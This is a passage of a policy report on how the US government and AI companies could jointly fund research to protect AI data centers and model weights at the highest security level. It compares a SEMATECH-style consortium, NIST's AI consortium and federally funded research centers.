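# Institutional models for joint government-industry security research on AI infrastructure

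## What the research has to deliver and why it needs both sides

AI infrastructure is the data centers, chips and software that companies use to train and run AI models. Its most valuable contents are model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safety training. In the United States, a few private companies own the most advanced models, while the people who know most about how a foreign intelligence service would steal or sabotage them work for the government. Joint government-industry security research is work that both sides fund, staff or steer to build defenses that neither could build alone. The United States has organized research of this kind before, in semiconductors, nuclear weapons and defense, using very different legal forms.

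### Security Level 5

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the usual benchmark for the strongest protection. It is the top of a five-level scale that RAND, a nonprofit policy research institute, introduced in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops organized cybercriminals and disloyal insiders, and SL5 should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The paper claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" such an attempt.

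In their design, the developer's network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, smaller "Weight Enclaves" hold the only machines that handle the weights, and hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how many bytes can leave per second. As a hypothetical example, a two-terabyte set of weights would take about 230 days to leak through a link capped at 100 kilobytes per second, even if an attacker controlled every machine inside. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the cap, and it works only if the weights are far larger than the legitimate outputs that have to leave. It also does little to protect other secrets. In *Security*, a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable research insight may fit in a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to guard than weights.

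The cap also has drawbacks, because each enclave must sit in a single building and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. This may make training one model across several sites impossible, or at least very different from current practice.

No existing facility meets this standard. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also lead author of the 2024 RAND report, argues that no facility or security plan today can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined, highly capable state. A locked vault could protect weights that nobody uses, but a developer needs large numbers of chips exchanging data at very high speed and researchers constantly changing the software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to common security standards,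 which assume that dangerous traffic crosses the boundary of a data center, where a defender can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips over high-speed links that have no such inspection points. A long training run also saves regular checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy of the model.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI companies can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4, defense against highly sophisticated attackers, in two to three years, using only private money. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives a similar estimate for SL3, listing 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. For SL5, Gekker and colleagues estimate at least five years and consider active support from national security agencies necessary.

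RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, concludes that operators can build SL5 facilities today with proven technologies. These facilities would only run finished models (the step known as inference), with fixed software, limited connectivity and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and still calls for detailed design and prototyping first. This conclusion is probably compatible with the five-year figure, because building a sealed facility for a finished model is mostly an engineering project, whereas building a secure one for a company that keeps training and experimenting depends on research with uncertain results. Both estimates are judgments about facilities that nobody has built, and they come from overlapping groups of people, since Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security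 Priorities* as well.

### The research tasks

Nevo divides the work into hardware, software, personnel, facilities, and security operations that apply to all four. Of these operations, attack testing is the most relevant here.

Tamper-resistant accelerators are the clearest hardware example. An accelerator is the specialized chip that does the heavy arithmetic of AI, and a server processor called the host normally controls it. At SL5, the accelerator has to protect its data even after an attacker has taken over the host. It must block the host from accessing the accelerator's memory, decrypt data only inside itself, and encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host processor to isolate memory, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.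 Physical attacks matter because a chip has to hold data unencrypted while it computes.

A subtler weakness is that an attacker might arrange individually harmless, approved operations into a sequence that carries secrets out. One possible remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, which a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated. Another is to merge many operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues consider both promising but leave open whether either can handle real training workloads.

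Someone also has to test the results. Nevo proposes specialized test beds where researchers try to break into AI hardware, including through side channels, which are clues such as power use, timing or radio emissions that reveal what a chip is doing. The answers would settle some expensive questions, including whether AI racks need all the shielding specified in the draft SL5 standard. The draft calls for racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

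Nevo writes that a leading AI company's software can run to billions of lines of code, far more than people can check by hand. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, already has a program, TRACTOR, that aims to translate C code into Rust automatically. Rust prevents many common memory errors. Nevo proposes that DARPA build on this work with tools that rewrite the core software of AI systems and replace insecure components with verified ones.

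One unsolved software problem is detecting material that an attacker has planted in outside training data to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods are not robust against sophisticated adversaries. They still require quarantine, automated screening and human review of flagged material, and count on research to produce better methods.

Personnel research has to produce a screening process that catches recruited insiders without halting hiring. The SL5 draft contains a "Private SF-86", modeled on the federal government's background questionnaire but restricted to sources a private employer may lawfully use. The draft also sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Nobody knows whether these measures are enough, and privacy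 laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Engineers could use a pilot to test the components together, train guards and operators, and find design faults before anyone commits to full-scale construction. Nevo expects that construction to cost tens of billions of dollars and the government to own the resulting sites.

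Finally, somebody has to attack the finished system as a hostile state would. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises under the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA. The attackers would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and some would start with an employee's credentials. Commercial testers can do parts of this, but they cannot reproduce state agencies' most advanced techniques.

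### What each side holds

Companies hold the chips, the code and the workloads. Chip designers have to decide what goes into the silicon before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, and any security feature they leave out has to wait for a later generation of chips. AI developers know how large their models are, how much data has to leave a protected area and which delays would ruin a training run. An outside researcher without this knowledge can easily design a protection that no developer would use.

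Government agencies have carried out and investigated the kind of operations that SL5 has to stop, so they have a better idea of which defenses fail. They also have protective techniques, some classified, including anti-tamper technology that the US government has declined to share in the past. Only the government and its contractors can get NSA "Type 1" encryption devices, which meet a higher standard than the commercial devices in the draft SL5 standard. Companies can use the Trusted Foundry program, a federal scheme for trusted chip suppliers, only if they are doing government work. Official background investigations also rely on legal powers that only the state has.

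Gekker and colleagues add secure sites with classified protections and counterintelligence support against foreign recruiters, neither of which companies can replicate at scale. But these are services that a research body could not supply, however well it worked. The case for joint research is strongest where one result needs knowledge from both sides. An accelerator that can survive a state laboratory's attempt to open it is a good example, because designing it requires knowledge of both the attacks and the chip's roadmap, and neither the chip designer nor the attacker has both.

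Government methods also need reworking before a company can use them. Thiergart thinks US clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies and extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site. She recommends adapting existing government capacities where possible and inventing new methods where necessary.

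Earlier public-private security partnerships offer only limited guidance for AI. Gekker and colleagues observe that the government was usually the main developer of the technology in those partnerships and could write security requirements into it from the beginning. With AI, private companies have built the technology first, and the government joins later as a partner with less control over the design.

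### Would companies do it anyway?

The standard economic argument for public involvement is that companies will spend too little on security at this level. Nevo gives two reasons. First, much of the harm from a compromised AI system falls on others. If a foreign state plants a hidden backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them. Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection is much more expensive than the one before, while the benefit spreads across society.

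AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their property, as Nevo grants. A stolen model is a direct loss to the company that paid to train it, and the loss grows if the model can do research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that much of the value of frontier models will soon come from automated research inside the company, and less from sales to customers, which should make theft and sabotage matter more to the owner. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and former security leaders from Google, voluntarily contributed to the standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The estimate that companies can reach SL4 with their own money implies that private motives can produce much of the security needed.

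Nevo cites the companies' published commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, enough against opportunistic professionals, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no commitment to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is useful evidence of what the companies were willing to promise, but it covers only the second version of each company's safety framework, both from 2025, and a company may do more than it promises. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some far behind.

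The market-failure argument therefore seems sound for the last and most expensive stretch, and weaker below it. It also doesn't fully justify joint research. If money or competition were the only obstacle, the government could pay a subsidy or impose the same rule on every company, and leave the engineering to them. The case for joint research also depends on the government's attack experience and classified techniques, which even a company with unlimited funds and perfect motives could not buy.

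This literature also involves commercial interests. *AI Security Priorities* has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that its call for public-private partnerships could expand Irregular's market, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look specifically for that bias. The paper's ranking of the field's priorities came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who placed public-private partnerships sixth in importance.

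### What exists in late 2026

The most direct effort is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, as its leaders. The task force had around 40 members in May 2025, and by the time of its draft standard its technical track alone had 100, including engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data center operators. Its goal, which it calls optionality, is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of a decision to do so, without having to operate under its restrictions before then.

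The Task Force posted version 0.1 of its standard in May 2026, though the document is dated March. It is a preliminary draft, written as an overlay on SP 800-53, the main federal catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 would add or change. It covers the items that take years to arrange, such as construction, chip features and vetting programs. The timeline depends on the threat, because the draft's main use case is a company close to fully automated AI research, and OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028. The institute thinks that without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after that threshold.

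The draft has several gaps that the government could help fill. Private vetting may be insufficient without classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. NSA encryption devices and the Trusted Foundry would be useful "if government cooperation is available". The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether self-certification gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

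The government's own work started with a comparison to scientific supercomputers, for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, already has security guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), released in July 2026 as the first public draft of NIST Special Publication 800-239, looks for threats to AI data centers that the older guidance misses. For instance, AI data centers are more exposed at the point of entry because they answer a stream of outside requests and pull in outside data. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and personnel to a separate initiative. Those areas include the vetting and chip-supply problems for which the Task Force most needs government help.

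The public comment period closed on September 25, 2026. The guidance is voluntary for companies, but Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says a final version could become part of federal procurement terms, as earlier NIST publications have.

The two efforts met at an online workshop on July 22 and 23. NIST organized it with the Department of War's supercomputing program, according to NIST's announcement, *Securing AI Data Center*. NIST's agenda lists presentations by the Task Force on its SL5 overlay and a companion set of building rules called AI705, by RAND on its SL3 standard, and by NIST staff on a framework for future AI data center standards. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent speakers. No speakers are listed from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Nvidia, although their staff may well have attended.

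A standard describes what a defense has to do, but somebody still has to invent the missing parts. The Task Force plans to develop its own prototypes and propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. The legal form those partnerships should take remains open.

### Instruments and vehicles

Federal agencies have five main instruments for working with outside parties on research:

- Under a contract, an agency buys goods or services for the government's own use and follows detailed procurement rules.
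- With a grant, an agency gives money for a public purpose and expects to take little part in the work.
- A cooperative agreement serves the same kind of purpose as a grant, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work.
- An other transaction is a federal agreement that is not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement and is free of many of their rules; an agency may use it only where Congress has given it the authority.
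- A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share research and divide the rights; the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but no money.

A vehicle is the wider legal and organizational form through which government and companies do research together, and it may use several of these instruments. Five candidates have a record in the United States: an industry consortium like SEMATECH, which chipmakers founded in 1987 with federal support; a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately operated body with a long-term tie to a sponsoring agency; the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories; the semiconductor research center that Congress ordered the Commerce Department to establish; and industry-led open hardware, such as the chip security design Caliptra. They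 differ most in how fast they can start, how long they last, how they handle secrets, who owns the results, and who controls the research agenda.

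## The industry consortium on the SEMATECH model

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a research consortium that 14 US chipmakers formed in 1987 and 1988. Its members jointly funded, staffed and steered the research, and the Defense Department paid half the costs.

The case for copying SEMATECH rests on incentives. Companies that spend their own money on research tend to choose problems they have, and they notice when a project is failing. Engineers on loan from member companies know what works in practice and bring the results back to their employers. Government money makes it harder for a large company to stay out, and it pays for benefits that reach non-members and the public. The arrangement suits pre-competitive research, work that rivals are willing to share because it does not decide who wins customers. Much of the hardware for SL5 plausibly fits that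 description. Several AI companies will need shielded racks and devices that limit how much data leaves a network, and none of them is likely to win customers by designing better ones.

### Money, people and a building

In the mid-1980s, US chipmakers were losing their market to Japan, mainly because their factories were worse. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said in a panel discussion published in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese plants got 98 percent of their silicon wafers through the production line, compared with 80 to 90 percent in the United States. He said they also produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

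In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, warned that the decline of the US semiconductor industry could threaten national security (Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003). The warning helped persuade the government to pay half of SEMATECH's planned budget of $200 million a year. The 14 members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Foreign companies could not join, and SEMATECH turned away Japan's NEC in 1988 even though it had a US plant.

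Under the formula the founders approved, each member owed 1 percent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, which was 15 percent of the industry's $100 million share of the budget. A company therefore owed nothing extra on chip sales above $1.5 billion. Flamm and Wang found no public record of what the members actually paid.

The federal half of SEMATECH's funding came as grants, which gave it more freedom than a defense contract with fixed milestones would have. Thomas Howell and Charles Wessner consider this important in *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The agreement with DARPA only required SEMATECH to write an operating plan each year in consultation with the government, rather than meet technical targets set years ahead. DARPA's program manager sat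 on the board without a vote. SEMATECH was a nonprofit corporation whose charter barred it from making chips for sale.

SEMATECH had 650 to 700 employees in its early years. About 220 of them were assignees, engineers whom member companies lent for six to 30 months. Robert Noyce, an Intel co-founder, and his successor as chief executive, William Spencer, pressed the companies to send their best people, which was a sacrifice for the smaller ones. An assignee in a program on lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, also had to make sure the member companies working on lithography got the information they needed. When senior engineers returned to their own companies, they could argue for adopting the results. However, some assignees promoted their employers' pet projects, and few had experience with budgets. SEMATECH eventually set up an investment council to decide between competing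 proposals.

SEMATECH's staff worked at a central facility in Austin, Texas, and spent much of their time coordinating work done by others. By the early 1990s the consortium was holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing problems. It also promoted technology roadmaps, which are shared schedules of the problems an industry has to solve and when it needs the solutions. A toolmaker with a roadmap can start developing a machine years before its customers are ready to order it.

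### The 1984 antitrust statute

A few years earlier, the companies might have been sued for holding meetings like these. Moore recalled that antitrust concerns had kept chipmakers from discussing their work except at certain conferences. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk by requiring courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. The Act also generally limits a venture's liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it has notified the antitrust authorities.

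Once the members could talk to each other, they discovered they were all working on much the same problems. Moore thought the benefit was large, though hard to quantify, because each company could avoid duplicating work and trying approaches that others had already found didn't work.

The act protects research, so a security consortium would have to stay close to that purpose. Testing shielded racks together and sharing the results would clearly fit. If AI developers also agreed to delay their most capable models until everyone had adopted the same security measures, the act would protect them much less, because they would be limiting what each company sells.

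### The turn to equipment suppliers

The founders first planned to run two production lines in Austin, one making memory chips with IBM's technology and the other with AT&T's. The plan failed, partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of chip technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which it was never going to do.

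The members' shared weakness was their suppliers. Most US toolmakers were small, and many sold a single product and declined when demand for it fell. SEMATECH shifted its main effort from manufacturing to equipment makers in February 1989, according to the timeline in Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*. Noyce left the central factory partly finished and put substantial funds into projects at companies and federal laboratories.

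Under the new program, as CSIS describes it, SEMATECH's members agreed on performance targets for a tool, and SEMATECH then contracted with a supplier to build it. The contract helped pay for the supplier's research. A third of the cleanroom in Austin became a test area where chipmakers and toolmakers worked side by side. Testers had expected to run each new tool as part of a complete production line, but they found that testing it alone and simulating the rest of the line gave equally accurate results 25 percent faster.

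Another technique was blind benchmarking. Members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each saw the full set with only its own figures identified. One company learned that it was paying more for electricity than any other member and used the data to negotiate a lower rate. Others learned they were behind their competitors.

The supplier program also produced SEMATECH's most expensive failure. It invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, and GCA closed anyway. Critics blamed a fixation on saving American companies in a global business. This problem would be harder for an AI security consortium, which would have better reasons than SEMATECH had to distrust foreign components.

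### What researchers have measured

Economists have published little on SEMATECH's effects. Flamm and Wang reviewed the literature and found only three studies that could be called rigorous.

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated the return that member companies earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. They surveyed the companies about the value of each project, but the companies had never tracked this consistently, so the answers were partly guesses. Where a company would not name a figure, the researchers counted the benefit as zero, so they considered their results too low. They did not estimate the return to society, which is what matters for deciding whether the government should have paid.

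Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied whether SEMATECH changed how much its members spent on research, to distinguish between two explanations for the consortium. Under their commitment hypothesis, companies joined to fund research that benefits everyone and that each would otherwise have left to its rivals. In that case, members' research spending should have risen by up to 1 percent of sales, about the size of the dues. Under their sharing hypothesis, companies joined to avoid duplicating research, and their spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow argued that only commitment justified a subsidy, since companies would have an incentive to save money without one.

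"High-Tech R&D Subsidies: Estimating the Effects of Sematech" used data on 71 companies from 1971 to 1993 to test how membership affected research spending as a share of sales. It controlled for each company's spending the year before, its age, its fixed characteristics, and industry-wide conditions that year. With larger companies given more weight, membership lowered research spending by an estimated 1.53 percent of sales (standard error 0.45). The paper concluded that this result was better explained by members sharing research, and so duplicating less of it, than by SEMATECH committing them to do more.

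Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Two tables of results had been switched. The estimate that treated all companies equally had a misplaced decimal point, so the reported reduction of 1.04 percent of sales was really about 0.01 percent. The sample was also poorly matched to the question, since 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors and only six had ever belonged to SEMATECH.

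After limiting the sample to companies that made or designed integrated circuits, they still found a long-run reduction of around 2 percent of sales. When they added 46 companies and five more years of data, the estimates became less stable. With a statistical method better suited to this kind of data, none of the effects differed reliably from zero. In the National Research Council's panel discussion, Flamm said there was roughly no difference between members and non-members, although the published paper leans toward a modest reduction.

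Even a solid estimate of the consortium's effect on members' research spending would not settle whether it was worthwhile. Suppose 14 companies would each have spent $1 million on the same test, and the consortium runs it once for $1 million. Research spending falls by $13 million, and every company still has the result. Sharing can also increase spending, because splitting the cost of preliminary work may make it profitable for each company to run its own follow-up project. A consortium can therefore be very useful even if its members spend less on research. Flamm and Wang reject Irwin and Klenow's conclusion about subsidies for similar reasons.

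In a 1996 dissertation, John Horrigan examined how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that made both chips and the computers or other systems containing them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialized chipmakers such as Intel gained little. Some non-members also seemed to benefit, which is evidence of the spillovers that could justify public funding.

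The most critical assessment comes from Benzmiller, who interviewed people involved in the program and concluded that the government got no tangible return on its investment. DARPA had repeatedly asked for work on custom chips and advanced lithography, but it had no power to set the research agenda, and the members had other priorities. Benzmiller nevertheless thinks DARPA's contributions were necessary to SEMATECH's commercial success. The government's failure to get the research it wanted seems a more serious warning for AI security than the arguments over research spending. The Pentagon could reasonably hope to benefit from a healthier chip industry even if SEMATECH ignored its requests. But a security consortium that produced only what its members already wanted might never develop the most expensive protections, which are the main reason for involving the government.

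Broader reviews are more favorable, with conditions. In 2017 the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies compared six semiconductor programs, including SEMATECH and Belgium's research center IMEC. It recommended budgets of $200 million to $300 million a year for ten years, with companies sharing the cost and leading the work. The National Academies' *The Role of Public–Private Partnerships in Supporting Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) summarizes that study and calls the record of such partnerships mixed. Its committee recommends stable funding for five to ten years and a focus on one segment of the supply chain at one stage of development, and advises against limiting membership to US organizations.

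One of the committee's examples shows that a consortium can do its engineering properly without the industry adopting the results. Intel, Samsung, TSMC and others joined a program in New York State to prepare for larger, 450-millimeter wafers. They developed the tools and tested them in factory conditions, but the program closed in 2017 and the industry has never switched to the larger wafers. An SL5 consortium could end the same way if companies helped design the protections and then decided not to buy them.

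### Credit for the industry's recovery

The US chip industry recovered during SEMATECH's lifetime. According to CSIS, US companies' share of the world semiconductor market rose from 43 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1994, while Japanese companies' share fell from 46 to 36 percent. Japan's advantage in yield, the proportion of usable chips, fell from 50 percent in 1985 to 9 percent in 1991.

The figures that SEMATECH's supporters often cite may also reflect other changes in the same period. In 1986, before SEMATECH existed, the United States and Japan signed an agreement to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost, and the Reagan administration enforced it with sanctions. US companies also moved into products where Japan was weaker. Intel, for example, gave up the main type of memory chip and concentrated on microprocessors. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, told the National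 Research Council panel that this kind of product innovation contributed a great deal to the recovery. He also pointed to Japan's long economic slump and to new chipmakers outside Japan that gave American toolmakers more customers. The yield comparison starts two years before SEMATECH was founded, so some of the improvement may predate it.

Comparing members with non-members does not help much to isolate SEMATECH's effect, because members reportedly accounted for at least 75 percent of US semiconductor sales, and only about five of the large, diversified chipmakers in Irwin and Klenow's data were never members. Moore remarked that Intel was paying more in taxes every quarter than the government's entire investment in SEMATECH. That would make it a very good investment if SEMATECH had caused Intel's success, but Moore said only that it had played a part. Howell and Wessner compare trade policy,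 joint research and the companies' own investment to the legs of a stool, and think it pointless to ask which mattered most. But anyone deciding whether to fund another consortium would want to know how much each contributed.

The members' own behavior is better evidence. Congress funded SEMATECH for five years and then extended its support, for a total of about $850 million. The industry then chose not to ask for more, which Moore said surprised people in Washington. CSIS dates the end of federal support to 1993, while Flamm and Wang date it to fiscal 1996. The later date fits the funding total better, because $850 million would last eight and a half years at about $100 million a year.

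After the subsidy ended, members paid more than they had before, so SEMATECH was very probably worth its cost to them. But their contributions did not fully replace the federal money, and the consortium shrank. It brought in foreign chipmakers, renamed itself International SEMATECH in 1999 and focused less on specifically American needs. A nanotechnology college in Albany, New York, eventually absorbed it. Howell and Wessner blame the loss of public funding for this decline and contrast SEMATECH with IMEC, which still gets about a quarter of its budget from public sources after 40 years.

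### Would AI companies have the same reasons to cooperate?

Howell and Wessner wanted the government to apply SEMATECH's lessons to chip research. The model needs little change for that purpose, since the industry and many of the companies are the same, but a "SEMATECH for AI" would need more. Gekker and colleagues and the SL5 Task Force both want companies and government to do security research together, and a SEMATECH-style body is one form this could take. The Task Force already brings together engineers from rival AI companies, though without SEMATECH's dues, laboratory or matching federal funds.

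SEMATECH's members were all chipmakers that depended on the same struggling suppliers. The members were large and most of the suppliers were small, so the members could agree on a specification, pay for its development and expect the suppliers to follow it. The relationships among AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers are more complicated. Developers rent computing power from cloud companies that build competing models. Google and Amazon both develop models, rent out data centers and design their own accelerators. Nvidia sells accelerators to most of the industry and is much larger than developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not need a consortium's financial support, and a $15 million membership fee would give a member little influence over its next chip.

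A consortium could still pool demand. If the large cloud companies and several developers all asked for the same tamper protection, Nvidia would have a stronger commercial reason to include it. A roadmap could help, because chip designers must commit to security features years before the chips reach a data center. But the companies with the most buying power are also designing their own alternatives to Nvidia's products, and may prefer to keep their requirements secret.

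Smaller suppliers more closely resemble the toolmakers of 1987. The market for shielded racks, data-capping devices and tamper sensors built to SL5 is probably too small to attract much private investment. An AI consortium could write a common specification, pay two or three suppliers to develop it, and test the results in a shared laboratory with engineers from the member companies. The Potomac Institute recommends that public-private research concentrate on low-volume products, which supports this approach. Horrigan's results suggest, tentatively, that companies involved at several levels, such as Google and Amazon, would gain the most from it.

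The companies would also need a way to measure their progress. SEMATECH's members could count usable chips and compare the results anonymously. AI companies could compare how quickly they fix software flaws or how many employees can access the model weights, but neither figure shows whether a system would survive an attack by a capable state. Testing that would require realistic attacks on the system, and the government has the best attackers. SEMATECH offers a precedent for bringing in government experts. In 1989 it signed a $110 million research agreement with Sandia National Laboratories, whose staff worked directly with small toolmakers. Sharing results would be harder for AI companies than it was for SEMATECH's members, because a list of a company's unfixed weaknesses would help an enemy attack it.

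AI companies also face less commercial pressure to cooperate on security than chipmakers faced to form SEMATECH. Intel and most of the US chip industry lost money in 1986, and companies that had always preferred to keep the government at a distance went to Washington for help. Even then, Clark McFadden, the lawyer who moderated the National Research Council panel, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without government participation. AI companies have reason to fear theft, but an undetected theft does not immediately cost them customers. They would probably need a larger government contribution, or a requirement to reach a certain level of security, before they lent a consortium their best engineers for a year or two.

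Irwin and Klenow's distinction is useful for deciding what the government should pay for. Some SL5 research, such as testing whether a particular rack leaks signals, would mainly save companies from duplicating work, and they could reasonably pay for most of it themselves. A federal match makes more sense for research on protections that mostly benefit the public, which fits the commitment hypothesis. But a match alone may not be enough, as DARPA's experience shows. The government could reserve part of its contribution for projects that it selects, although this would weaken the industry control that made SEMATECH attractive to its members. *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships (PPPs)* (Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues, 2021), a review for DARPA, found that companies value results less when they have no part in choosing the projects.

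A security consortium would probably do better to start with a few developers and data center operators and one narrow problem, such as testing accelerators against physical attack, than to recruit the whole AI industry. SEMATECH's founders struggled to agree even though they were all in the same business, and three of its 14 members had left by 1992.

### NIST's AI consortium

The federal government already has an AI consortium, but of a very different kind. NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and received more than 600 letters of interest. The consortium began work in early 2024 with over 200 organizations and had more than 290 by December 2024, when it held the meeting described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. NIST's membership list includes Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as a medical college and a seed company.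 MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as members.

Members join by signing a CRADA with NIST, and contribute expertise, products, data or models. They receive no federal money under the agreement, so the consortium has no equivalent of the Defense Department's matching funds for SEMATECH. SEMATECH paid suppliers to build machines, whereas NIST's members mainly help develop measurements, guidelines and draft standards for AI.

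On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The new mission gives more weight to innovation and the adoption of American AI, which FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, describes as part of a wider policy shift under President Trump. NIST planned six task groups:

- draft standards for testing AI systems
- data annotation for assessing AI's risks
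- methods of evaluation and measurement
- weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis
- templates for documenting models and datasets
- chemical and biological security

None of these groups is responsible for protecting data centers, chips or model weights. The intelligence analysis group covers leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack, but only as they relate to a language model's behavior.

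The consortium could add security research later. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, a summary of the official notice, reports that NIST may set up separate groups for national security research, choose their participants and impose extra security requirements. NIST postponed the rules for classified work until after the launch. A small group of this kind could be a starting point for SL5 research, but it would still need money and a laboratory.

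For now, much of the government's work with the leading AI companies happens through narrower arrangements. A NIST (2026) presentation from March lists agreements with frontier AI developers separately from the consortium. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that manages those agreements, also chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the NSA and the Departments of Energy and War. These arrangements are closer to the relationships SL5 needs, but they focus on testing what AI models can do.

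The larger consortium was still restarting in the summer of 2026. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated on July 30, existing members had to sign amended agreements, and NIST expected activities to resume in earnest in August. Each employer's agreement must name every participating employee, and a new team member cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment. Members must limit their public statements about the consortium to text that NIST supplies. NIST can manage hundreds of organizations this way, but the process would be slow for a laboratory that needs to borrow an engineer within a week.

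## The federally funded research and development center

In a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the sponsoring agency defines the mission and provides most of the money, while a university, a nonprofit or a separate unit of a company employs the staff. Caltech, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

The best argument for using an FFRDC is that it can work with parties that do not trust each other. Testing an accelerator against physical attack, for example, requires secrets from both a chip designer and an intelligence agency. The designer has good reason to withhold its plans from a rival, or from a defense contractor that may become one. The agency cannot share its methods with a consortium of hundreds of members. Both could plausibly share their secrets with an FFRDC, because it sells no products and has to stay out of most competitions for federal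 work.

An FFRDC also avoids the problem DARPA had with SEMATECH, whose members did not share the government's research priorities. The center's sponsor can pay for expensive protections that no company would choose to develop first.

### The rules, before and after the rewrite

The rules for FFRDCs are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The Trump administration is rewriting the whole regulation. The FAR Council, the interagency body in charge, began posting replacement text in 2025, and agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which let them depart from the regulation before it is officially changed. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025) put the replacement text into force at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, effective January 15, 2026 for most parts.

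The official regulation, *Part 35* (2026), still had the old wording on March 13, 2026. The council proposed a permanent replacement on September 18, with comments due by October 19. The changes listed in ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) concern ordinary research solicitations rather than FFRDCs. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all agencies have adopted the interim text, and the council has given no date for final rules.

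The Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025) reproduces that interim text. An agency that wants to establish a center must take these steps:

- verify that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively
- publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action and ask for comments, unless a law requires the center
- notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy
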